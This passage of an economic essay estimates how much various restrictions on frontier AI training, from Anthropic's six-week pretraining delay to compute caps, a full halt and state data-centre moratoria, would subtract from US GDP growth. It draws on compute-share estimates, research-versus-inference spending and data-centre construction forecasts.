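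Furman's simulation supports the claim even less. Without the buildout and the share-price gains, unemployment would have been 0.3 percentage points higher by the third quarter of 2026, with the increase spread over two years or more. The Sahm rule, a common warning sign of recession, requires the three-month average unemployment rate to rise half a percentage point above its low of the previous year.

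Byron Gangnes of the University of Hawaiʻi found a larger effect than Furman did. Gangnes estimates that without AI investment and the rise in share wealth, growth over the past year would have been between half a percentage point and just over one point weaker, at roughly 1% to 1.5% (UH News, *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom*, 2026). Most of the difference from Furman seems to come from consumer spending. Gangnes attributes $255 billion to $509 billion of consumer spending, or 0.8% to 1.5% of GDP, to AI-related share gains since late 2022. That is several times the effect in Furman's model. Gangnes still concludes that the economy would probably not have been in recession.

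Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, also rejects the claim for the period up to early 2026. Investment in the AI-related categories contributed 0.76 points to growth in the first half of 2025, compared with an average of 0.4 between 2007 and 2019, so only about 0.35 points of it was unusual. Even after adding the wealth effect and rounding up generously, Bivens gets no more than about one point. Losing all of that quickly could bring the economy close to a recession.

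### A sudden reversal

An economy that loses the boom has to adjust at once, whereas one that never had it would have had years to put its workers and money to other uses. FRB/US is roughly symmetric, so when Furman removes both the data-centre spending and the share-price gains, the boom's effects reverse, and they arrive faster. Growth falls by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Starting from a little over 2%, that would leave growth between 1.5% and 2%.

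The result is mild mostly because imports fall along with investment. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) also argues, without a model, that the end of the investment boom would leave GDP nearly unchanged if a dollar less of investment and a dollar less of imports have about equal knock-on effects. Capital Economics expects slower growth without a recession, partly because data-centre projects take a long time to finish and technology companies have hired few people (EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026). Its forecast assumes that demand for AI services stays firm. The equipment makers of Taiwan and South Korea would bear more of the loss.

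Share prices are the larger risk for the United States. When the market lost about $3 trillion in early November 2026, Chinn calculated that annual consumption would fall by $80 billion, less than 0.4% of the total, if households cut spending by 2.6 cents for each dollar of wealth lost. In an earlier Econbrowser calculation, Chinn instead used Bigot and Espic's estimate of this effect. It implied that if household wealth stopped growing in 2026 after adjusting for inflation, consumption growth would fall by about one percentage point and GDP growth by about two-thirds of a point. The S&P 500 would have to fall by only about 7% between June and December for that to happen.

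In Baker's much worse case, a 30% fall in the market would destroy roughly $24 trillion. If people spend 3 cents less for each dollar of wealth lost, consumption would drop by $720 billion, a little over 2% of GDP. Baker thinks this and a collapse in AI investment would together almost certainly cause a recession. The calculation probably overstates the drop in consumption, because it applies the 3-cent rate to the whole market, including shares owned by foreign investors and institutions. Bivens puts households' own shares at about $40 trillion. A 30% fall would cost households $12 trillion, and consumption would drop by about 1.1% of GDP at the 3-cent rate, or less than 0.4% at Furman's rate of 1 cent.

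A fall of that size would still be serious. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, by Atlanta Fed economists Mitra and Rapach (2026), projects substantial declines in consumption if the S&P 500 loses 25%, 35% or 50%. In October 2025, Oxford Economics modelled a technology downturn in which investment slowed and share prices fell together. According to Fortune (2025), US growth in 2026 dropped to 0.8% in the milder of the firm's two scenarios, which its lead economist described as "flirting with recession".

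Furman has doubts about the mild result. In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, Furman (2026) writes that if the AI boom is hiding a big problem, he would expect to find it in the financial system, and that his modelling can't capture it. The simulation leaves out lender failures and companies cancelling sound projects because credit has dried up.

The risk has grown as companies have turned to debt. Capital spending by the five biggest AI spenders used up about half the cash their businesses generated in 2024 and 95% over the most recent four quarters. New borrowing paid for about 9% of that spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. Smaller companies are in a weaker position. CoreWeave borrows to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out, and its unsecured bonds now yield about 15%. Insurance against a default by Oracle, which is borrowing heavily to build data centres for OpenAI,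 costs about four times as much as a year earlier.

Furman still considers a repeat of 2008 unlikely. Before that crisis, the firms holding risky mortgages had often borrowed 30 or 40 times their own capital, much of it overnight, against securities that everyone believed were safe. Many of today's private credit funds owe about one dollar for each dollar of their own capital, and their debts come due on a schedule closer to that of their loans. Household debt has fallen from 98% of GDP at its 2008 peak to 66%. Lenders to the riskiest AI companies already charge for the risk of default, so a default would surprise them less.

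Lenzu is less reassured that the risk is spread among many lenders. Insurers, asset managers and pension funds often hold corporate bonds, data-centre securities and private loans that all depend on AI revenue, so one loss of confidence could hit the same institution several times. Some of the obligations, including hundreds of billions of dollars in future leases, will not appear on balance sheets for years. An estimate that a reversal would take half a percentage point off growth therefore assumes that lenders absorb their losses and keep lending to everyone else.

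## How much of the spending depends on frontier training

Furman's reversal removes the whole boom at once. A rule against frontier training would do the same only if the second premise held, that companies buy nearly all of this equipment either to train frontier models or because they expect better ones. The share used for training itself is easier to estimate. It is the frontier developers' share of AI computing power (*compute*) multiplied by the share of their compute that goes to research.

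### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that the five developers with the most AI compute probably had less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. The five are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Compute is measured in H100 equivalents, so a chip that can do twice as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two.

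In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave a figure for each developer:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Total | 6.13 | |

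Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the method differs by company. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the power that each type of Nvidia chip draws. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill and typical rental prices, was nearly the same, at 1.64 million chips. Epoch AI allows for more error in the Anthropic estimate because it starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a figure that OpenAI, a competitor, gave its own investors.

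Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use. Google had about 3.4 million H100 equivalents in operation, and its finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute serves the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research take up 35% of that half and 57% of the other:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

That gives the 1.58 million in the table. The range is so wide because nobody outside Google knows the two percentages. Meta is similar, with about half of its compute going to the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

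The world total is uncertain too. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running. The longer delay would also mean fewer running chips at Google and Meta, and allowing for this with Epoch AI's own ranges lowers the five developers' total to about 5.6 million, or 47% of the world total. Without that adjustment, their share would be 51%. The September data therefore support the May conclusion, though not by a wide margin if installation is slow.

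The rest of the compute goes to smaller developers of language models, companies running freely downloadable models, and companies working on recommendation systems or AI for images, video, biology and robotics. Some of these companies also train models, but a rule aimed only at the frontier would cover few of them.

For investment, the developers' share of new chips matters more than their share of all chips, and it is larger. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind added about 3.5 million H100 equivalents in 2025. World compute roughly tripled that year, so they accounted for about a third of the increase, and they held 28% of the total at the end of the year. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their compute again in 2026 while the world total tripled. If the other three developers kept their shares, the five would hold about 45% of world compute by the end of 2026.

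Epoch AI also calculates that if that gap in growth rates lasted, OpenAI and Anthropic would go from 20% of world compute to 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The second premise would then be much closer to true than it was in 2025.

### Research and inference

Few frontier developers publish how they divide their compute between research and inference, but there are estimates for several companies:

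| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | About $2 billion | Just over 70% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

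MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that published accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports. Epoch AI derived the $2.7 billion from Anthropic's revenue of $4.5 billion and a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue. Epoch AI calls the result somewhat speculative.

Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 has newer figures, but reports of the company's spending conflict. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, a total of $12.1 billion. But the nine-month and third-quarter totals in Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, imply that compute and infrastructure for all purposes cost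 only $8.9 billion in that half-year.

The $9.7 billion is therefore probably the whole research budget, including salaries. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, of which only about $8 billion was for compute. If Anthropic's $2.4 billion was all compute, $6.5 billion, or 73% of the total, was left for research and everything else. Some of that may have gone to free accounts or the company's own office work, so the research share could be lower. It still seems unlikely to have fallen much below its 2025 level of 60%, even though revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year.

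Spending has grown quickly since then. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. If OpenAI again uses half of that for research, it will spend about $25 billion on research compute in one year. These sums are mostly rent. They don't equal investment in any given year because a cloud company that buys a chip in 2026 recovers the cost over several years.

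There is less evidence for the other developers. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind may have used about a million H100 equivalents for research at the end of 2025, which would be a little over 60% of its compute. An estimate of 60% for the five together is reasonable, but it is based mostly on two companies.

Research and inference have also become harder to separate. Companies developing a model use existing models to write training data. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to good attempts. Generating those attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering a customer. OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of this usage, at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. A rule limiting training runs might not restrict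 that use.

### The final training run

AI companies use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final runs in 2024, or 9.6% of its research compute spending. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating data, and training models that the companies never released.

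For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total research compute from the published accounts and estimated the cost of each final run from the number of arithmetic operations it needed:

Cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. At 25% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ operations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs about 11 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu consider utilisation of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour plausible, so the same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million.

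MiniMax's share is high partly because of its video models, whose training costs are especially uncertain. Without them, its final runs would be about 12% of research compute, although this understates the share because the total still includes research on video. The percentages are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of computing operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

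A ban on large final runs would directly stop roughly 10% to 23% of research spending, but it could also affect the rest. Companies do many of their other experiments to prepare for a large run, and would have less reason to pay for them if they could never start it. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much research budgets would change overall.

### Multiplying the shares

With 45% of AI compute at frontier developers and 60% of that going to research:

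0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27

So research at frontier developers uses about 27% of the world's AI compute. Final runs take at most about a quarter of that, or 7% of AI compute, and less than 3% if OpenAI's figure for 2024 is typical. The next table shows how far the results move with less and more generous assumptions:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers' share of AI compute | 30% | 45% | 55% |
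| Research share of their compute | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| **Frontier research as a share of AI compute** | **15%** | **27%** | **41%** |
| Final runs' share of research | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| **Final runs as a share of AI compute** | **1.5%** | **4%** | **10%** |

The low case for the developers' share assumes that every chip sold by the end of 2025 is running. The high case puts all five developers at the top of their ranges, which is unlikely. For research, the low figure is OpenAI's for 2025, and the high figure is slightly above Anthropic's 73%. The final-run shares are the least certain because they come from three companies, only one of which was at the frontier.

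These are all shares of world compute, but the argument from growth is about US spending. The five developers are American, and much of the compute they don't use is in other countries, so their share of US compute is probably higher. If three-quarters of the world's AI chips were in the United States, and the five used none abroad, their 45% of world compute would be 60% of US compute. Frontier research's share would rise from 27% of world compute to 36% of US compute.

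Other adjustments lower the figure. Newer chips do more operations per dollar, and the fastest-growing developers have more of them, so those developers' share of the spending is probably smaller than their share of the compute. Only about half of the $840 billion buildout is above Furman's pre-boom trend. If that half is the AI part, frontier research directly accounts for about 14% of the whole buildout.

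### Building for models that don't exist yet

Someone who accepts all of this arithmetic can still defend the second premise by arguing that inference spending also depends on frontier training, though less directly than research spending does. A data centre ordered in 2026 may open in 2028 and run for years, mostly serving models that nobody has trained yet. Investors pay for it because they expect those models to be worth using.

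A formula helps to separate the points in dispute:

Dependent share = d × (1 − r) + (1 − d) × e

- *d* is the direct share, 27% in the middle case.
- *r* is the fraction of research compute that customers would take over if training stopped.
- *e* is the fraction of all other AI spending that companies would cancel without the prospect of new frontier models.

| Research compute that customers take over (r) | Other spending that needs new models (e) | AI spending that depends on frontier training |
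|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0% |
| None | None | 27% |
| Half | A quarter | 32% |
| Half | Half | 50% |
| None | Half | 64% |
| None | All | 100% |

Sacks's claim that stopping progress in AI would halt the economy is true only if the actual values are close to those in the last row. The result depends much less on the direct share than on *e*, which nobody has measured.

The best evidence that much of the spending depends on frontier training comes from Anthropic's revenue. Lorica (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO* that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue. Lorica concludes that Anthropic can't easily slow down model development, because cutting research might raise profits for a while but would give competitors an opening. The company's plans also suggest that it depends on frontier training. In *Anthropic Files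 Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as betting on using AI to improve AI and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

Both points are about competition between developers. Customers switch to a new model because it is better, or sometimes cheaper, than the one they have. If no better model came out, most of them would presumably keep using the old one. The 80% measures how fast customers upgrade, so it is weak evidence of how many would leave if there were nothing to upgrade to. Likewise, a company that stops training while its rivals continue will lose customers to them, but a rule that stops every company at once doesn't have this effect.

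Restricting frontier training could also have a slower effect on spending. Freely downloadable models were about six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity skills in October 2026, by Epoch AI's measure. If the frontier stood still and these cheaper models caught up, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to cut prices, and might struggle to pay for the data centres they have ordered. Total use of AI could still rise, because the same work would cost less. Existing chips would stay in use, but the companies that planned to pay for more would have less money to do so.

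Growth in spending probably depends most on expectations of future demand. Demand rose in early 2026 largely because models had become much better at coding and at working through long tasks on their own. Companies can keep finding new customers for existing models for some time, but those models can't produce another jump in demand like that one. A company deciding in 2026 whether to double its capacity by 2028 has to guess whether another jump will happen.

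### Demand for the models that exist

Customers are already paying for a great deal of inference. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $40 billion by August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Some of this growth came from new models, so it doesn't prove that sales of existing ones would have kept rising.

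The shortage of compute is more direct evidence of unmet demand. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that even record capital spending was not buying enough compute. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, although chips normally lose value as they age. By the third quarter, Anthropic was short enough of compute to spend $5 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term capacity. According to its filing, short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts (quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

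However, training contributes to the chip shortage. OpenAI and Anthropic bid for chips both to serve customers and to do research, and the rental price doesn't show which use pushed it up. Stopping frontier research would immediately ease the shortage, perhaps end it, and remove one reason to build so fast.

Companies could reuse the chips without much technical trouble. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic's software for assigning work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. In 2026 xAI rented out its entire Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to its competitor Anthropic, which agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for that and part of a second site. The deal shows that chips easily find a new user, but not that serving customers would use all their capacity, because Anthropic may be using some of them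 for research.

It is harder to estimate how fast customers could absorb so much capacity. If 60% of the five developers' compute moved from research to inference, the capacity for serving customers would become two and a half times as large. Demand would fill that in about seven months if it grew 47% a quarter, Anthropic's third-quarter rate, or in about ten months if it tripled every year, like OpenAI's revenue. It could take longer because demand might grow more slowly without new models, and because the same chips keep getting better at inference. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

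In the meantime, developers with spare research chips would have less need to order new ones. So even if every existing chip stayed in use, a restriction could reduce investment for most of a year.

Long contracts would soften that. By November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Earlier reports gave totals from $475 billion to about $800 billion, mainly because they left out some leases or later deals. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) gives the timetable:

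| Due | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
| From then to the end of 2030 | $377.7 billion | About $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | About $30 billion |

Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so its contracts already require it to spend much more. It owes much of the contracted money regardless of how much its models are used, according to Kahn, and a rule against training would not cancel that debt. Cloud companies with signed contracts would have good reason to finish the data centres they had started.

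But Anthropic's commitments will turn into spending only if it can pay. At the end of September it had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the first year's payments. Its own customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases, and many can leave at short notice. To pay an average of $116 billion a year from late 2027, Anthropic needs revenue well above the current rate, and its investors expect much of that revenue to come from new models. The commitments are therefore good evidence that spending would hold up for a year or so after a restriction. For later years, they show how much the company has bet on better models.

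The present level of AI spending looks much less dependent on frontier training than its planned growth does. Within about a year, customers could probably use at least half of the compute that now goes to research. If companies also cancelled between a quarter and a half of their other AI spending, about a third to a half of the total would depend on frontier training. This range is a judgement, and a long or permanent halt to frontier training would raise it, because companies would have less reason to expand with each year that passed without a better model.

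## What different restrictions would subtract from growth

Proposals to restrict frontier AI range from a delay of a few weeks at one company to a worldwide halt lasting years, so no single figure can settle the third premise. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much any of them would reduce GDP. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) model pauses in detail, but they focus on how a pause would change the risk of catastrophe. The closest economic estimates are for the end of the whole AI boom.

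The three cases below adapt those estimates to a training restriction. They are rough calculations rather than published results, and they leave out any later effect on productivity.

### What each measure would stop

Anthropic's own delay is the mildest example. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft and to make the model behave as intended more reliably. Smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic still owed its suppliers for most of the compute it had ordered.

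The same essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements. The first three, risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, would not stop training unless they found a problem. The fourth is a speed limit, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. It is meant to keep AI systems from improving themselves faster than people can check the results. The wait applies to AI research, so the company could presumably sell the new model in the meantime. The fifth element, pacing the frontier, includes a government power to block risky training.

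Congress is considering something similar. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of them law, that would all let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, by which time the company has already paid to train it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, giving companies that long to change their plans.

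A cap on training compute would limit the number of computing operations, either for one training run or for all of a company's research. A cap on single runs would directly affect only final runs and the largest experiments, which together use a small part of AI compute. If that cap stayed the same while companies kept adding chips, it would matter more each year.

An open-ended halt would be the strictest restriction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a long moratorium may be the only way to gain enough time to solve the main safety problems. The moratorium would still allow narrow AI systems for work such as biology and medicine. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks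 reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years. Amodei, by contrast, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Bans on building data centres

Two large states have restricted data centres rather than training. Companies can still train models under these rules, but only in data centres they already have or can build elsewhere.

On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, moved to pause state permits for new large data centres for up to a year while regulators write rules on energy, water and other environmental effects. CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* confirms that the pause took effect. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that the biggest data centres had not been going to New York, so the pause probably cost the national economy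 very little. Maine's governor vetoed a similar measure, and proposals in at least a dozen other states have made little progress.

Texas matters much more. Its governor, Greg Abbott, announced a moratorium on connecting new data centres to the state's grid on 3 August. On 21 September he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to them (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). The pause is meant to last until the state has audited the planned projects' use of electricity, water and tax breaks. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large data centres could face delays but that the grid order left out many other projects.

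The economics writer Noah Smith responded to the Texas order in Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*. Smith argues that bans in a few states had not mattered because the projects went to places like Texas. If nearly every state or the federal government banned data centres, he argues, the bans would cut off the main source of US growth, put many people out of work and shrink their retirement savings. Smith favours limits in the long run, because AI may become valuable enough for its owners to outbid households for energy, but he fears the short-run damage to an economy he already considers weak.

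A construction ban would first hit the part of the buildout with the largest share of US production. Using Furman's import shares, cancelling $1 billion of buildings removes about $900 million of US production, while cancelling $1 billion of computers removes only about $100 million. But *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) puts spending on data-centre buildings at an annual rate of about $40 billion in the first half of 2025. Stopping all of it would remove about $36 billion of US production a year, or roughly 0.11% of GDP. Equipment spending would hold up while companies filled the buildings they had finished, then fall.

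Even if a national ban eventually removed all the above-trend spending, the lost US production would be worth about 0.33% of GDP, which is noticeable but not enough to severely damage the economy. Smith's point about retirement savings is stronger, since a large fall in share prices could do more harm than the lost construction.

A national ban also looks unlikely. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports that Oxford Economics expects any federal legislation on AI to take effect gradually and leave state and local governments with more influence over the buildout.

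### If only research computing is cut

Suppose that a rule ends frontier research, companies stop buying chips for it, and the rest of the buildout continues. Research at frontier developers uses about 27% of AI compute, and the American-made part of the above-trend spending is about 0.33% of GDP:

0.33% × 27% = 0.09% of GDP

That is about $29 billion a year in a $33 trillion economy. If all of it disappeared within a year, growth would fall from 2% to 1.9% that year, with no further loss the year after. The loss would be 0.05% of GDP using the low estimate of research's share (15%) and 0.14% using the high estimate (41%). These figures leave out knock-on effects, which roughly cancel out in Furman's simulation.

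The result also depends on what happens to the chips that researchers no longer need. Imagine a fleet of 100 chips, 27 of them used for research, whose owners plan to triple it to 300 within a year and keep the same split. They would buy 200 chips, and the enlarged fleet would have 81 for research and 219 for everything else. The table shows how many they would buy after a ban on research:

| Research chips that customers take over | Chips bought | Fall in purchases | Loss of GDP |
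|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119 | 40% | 0.13% |
| The 27 already installed | 146 | 27% | 0.09% |
| All 81, including those not yet bought | 200 | None | None |

In the first row, chips no longer used for research do work that would otherwise have needed new chips, so purchases fall by more than research's share of the fleet. This extra fall is temporary. If the fleet kept tripling, purchases in the second year would be 27% below the original plan.

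The loss to GDP could be larger if the existing chips stood idle, because the cost of developing a model can count as investment in the national accounts. OpenAI alone may spend about $25 billion on research compute in 2026, or 0.08% of GDP, and that investment would stop too. But AI companies are paying high prices for short-term capacity, so other users would probably take most of the chips.

### If the buildout stops growing

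A longer restriction could also lead companies to stop expanding, because they would expect less demand without better models. Furman's two paths to the end of 2028 give a rough idea of the effect. GDP ends up 0.25% lower if above-trend spending levels off than if it keeps rising, a difference of about $80 billion a year at the economy's present size. Spread over the nine quarters from the third quarter of 2026, that difference lowers growth by about 0.11 percentage points a year. The unemployment rate ends up about 0.1 percentage points higher.

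This assumes that spending would have kept rising without a restriction, which several forecasters doubt. The projections reported by Ma show the five largest spenders investing nearly $800 billion in 2026 and then $1 trillion in each year from 2027 to 2030. Their spending would therefore stay flat in dollars after 2027 and fall as a share of GDP. Capital Economics expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and fall in 2028, according to Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*. Goldman Sachs also thinks that AI's boost to the economy is close to its peak, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*.

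If they are right, a restriction would be blamed for some losses that would have happened anyway, and its own effect by 2028 would be smaller than 0.25%. The effect would be larger if spending fell instead of levelling off. How quickly spending could fall depends mostly on the projects companies have already planned.

### How planned projects carry on

Brandsaas and colleagues followed US data-centre projects from 2003 to September 2025 to see how plans turn into spending. They found that:

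- About a third of planned projects never start.
- The others take about 11 months on average to go from plan to construction.
- Construction takes longer for more expensive projects.

For the last of these, they estimated a formula, where V is the project's cost in billions of dollars:

Months of construction = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(V)

A $1 billion project takes about 19 months, and the $8.2 billion campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's example would take about two years. If a company planned a campus just before a restriction, much of the spending could therefore come two or three years later.

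There was a great deal in planning when the data ended. New plans had averaged about $7 billion a year from 2019 to 2022, but companies added over $900 billion of them in the first nine months of 2025. The economists then forecast spending for three different rates of new planning. The contributions below are to growth before adjusting for inflation:

| New plans, compared with 2024–25 | Annual rate of spending, end of 2026 | Annual rate of spending, end of 2027 | Gross contribution in 2027 | Net contribution in 2027 |
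|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $413 billion | $357 billion | −0.17 point | −0.08 point |
| The same | $464 billion | $612 billion | +0.45 point | +0.20 point |
| Double | $526 billion | $921 billion | +1.21 points | +0.53 point |

The first row shows the scenario closest to a training restriction that made companies much less willing to plan new data centres. Even then, spending at the end of 2027 is about twice the $179 billion forecast for the end of 2025. The net contribution to growth in 2027 is 0.28 percentage points lower than if companies kept planning data centres at the same pace. This may overstate the loss, because the forecast treats 44% of the spending as American production. Using Furman's 25%, the difference would be about 0.16 points.

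But the low-planning case would get worse after 2027. Plans from the start of 2024 to September 2025 totaled about $1.2 trillion, or nearly $700 billion a year. If new plans stayed at a quarter of that pace and a third of them fell through, spending would eventually settle at around $115 billion a year. The drop from $357 billion would reduce American production by another 0.2% to 0.3% of GDP.

Companies might also abandon more projects. Brandsaas and colleagues calculate that average spending would be about 18% lower if companies abandoned 45% of planned projects instead of 33%. That would reduce the $357 billion to a little over $290 billion.

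Actual spending seems to have grown more slowly than the plans implied. The forecast for the second quarter of 2026 was an annual rate of $370 billion, with 90% of the simulations between roughly $240 billion and $450 billion. Actual spending, counting data-centre buildings and above-trend computer investment as the forecast does, was probably between $230 billion and $260 billion, depending on the exact trend. That is near or below the bottom of the forecast range. Furman's measure gives about $430 billion for the following quarter, but it also includes communications equipment.

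How much a restriction would reduce spending depends partly on what caused the shortfall. More unfinished work remains to support spending after a rule takes effect if shortages of power, workers or equipment have delayed projects than if companies have quietly cancelled them.

### If the boom ends

In Furman's scenario, where both the buildout and the share-price gains reverse, GDP would be about 0.75% lower after two years, or $250 billion a year. A training restriction would have this effect only if investors decided that AI profits depended on models nobody could now train, and companies cancelled most of their projects.

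Econbrowser says a change in expected government policy is one of the things that could lower hopes for AI and bring down share prices. It doesn't expect such a fall to shrink GDP, because consumption was already growing by 2.5% a year, but it adds that disorderly markets could raise uncertainty and weaken demand further.

A much more pessimistic column in the Gulf Times points out that technology investment has fallen after every technology boom since the Second World War, including by 18.6% over the two years after the dot-com bubble burst. It estimates that a fall of only 5% would bring the United States dangerously close to recession, which seems too large an effect. Investment in information processing equipment and software is about 5% of GDP, so cutting it by 5% would reduce spending by about 0.25% of GDP before subtracting imports. Falling share prices or tighter credit would have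 to multiply that loss several times to wipe out growth of 2%.

Debt is the most plausible way for that to happen. If a halt lowered AI developers' revenue, they might be unable to make the payments they have promised for compute. The companies that borrowed to build data centres for them could then default, and their lenders could become more cautious with other borrowers, including those with no connection to AI. Anthropic's cash and credit would cover about two years of payments at the first year's rate, but its payments rise sharply after that. Ma reports that the borrowing costs of weaker AI companies had already soared by October 2026.

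Lower interest rates would soften the fall. The Federal Reserve already cuts rates gradually in Furman's simulation, and it could cut them faster. The yield on 10-year Treasury bonds was about 5% in September 2026, so market rates had plenty of room to come down. The Fed might hesitate if inflation stayed high, and traders that month expected it to raise rates. But Oxford Economics argues that a slower buildout would ease inflation, because weaker demand for chips would make electronic goods cheaper. Lower rates would also help housing and the other construction that the boom may have displaced.

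### Which measures fit which case

Most current proposals would subtract less from growth than any of the three cases. Anthropic used about a fifth of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025, and final training runs take perhaps 15% of research compute. If the company had cancelled six weeks of the related purchases instead of postponing them, the loss would have been around $100 million, far too small to affect the growth figures.

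The 60-to-90-day wait would subtract at most a quarter of 0.09%, or about 0.02%, of GDP. This upper limit is based on the extreme assumption that every frontier developer would stop all its research for 90 days a year and buy correspondingly fewer chips.

| Measure | Closest case | Rough loss of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay at one company | Well below the research cut | Less than 0.001% |
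| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps with AI research | Below the research cut | At most 0.02% |
| Government power to block training | Research cut if it leads to long delays, levelling off if investors expect frequent use | 0 to 0.25% |
| Cap on training compute | Research cut at first, levelling off if the cap stays fixed for years | Up to 0.09%, then up to 0.25% |
| Open-ended halt to frontier training | Levelling off, or reversal if share prices collapse | 0.25% to 0.75% |
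| National ban on building data centres | Between levelling off and reversal | 0.3% to 0.75% |

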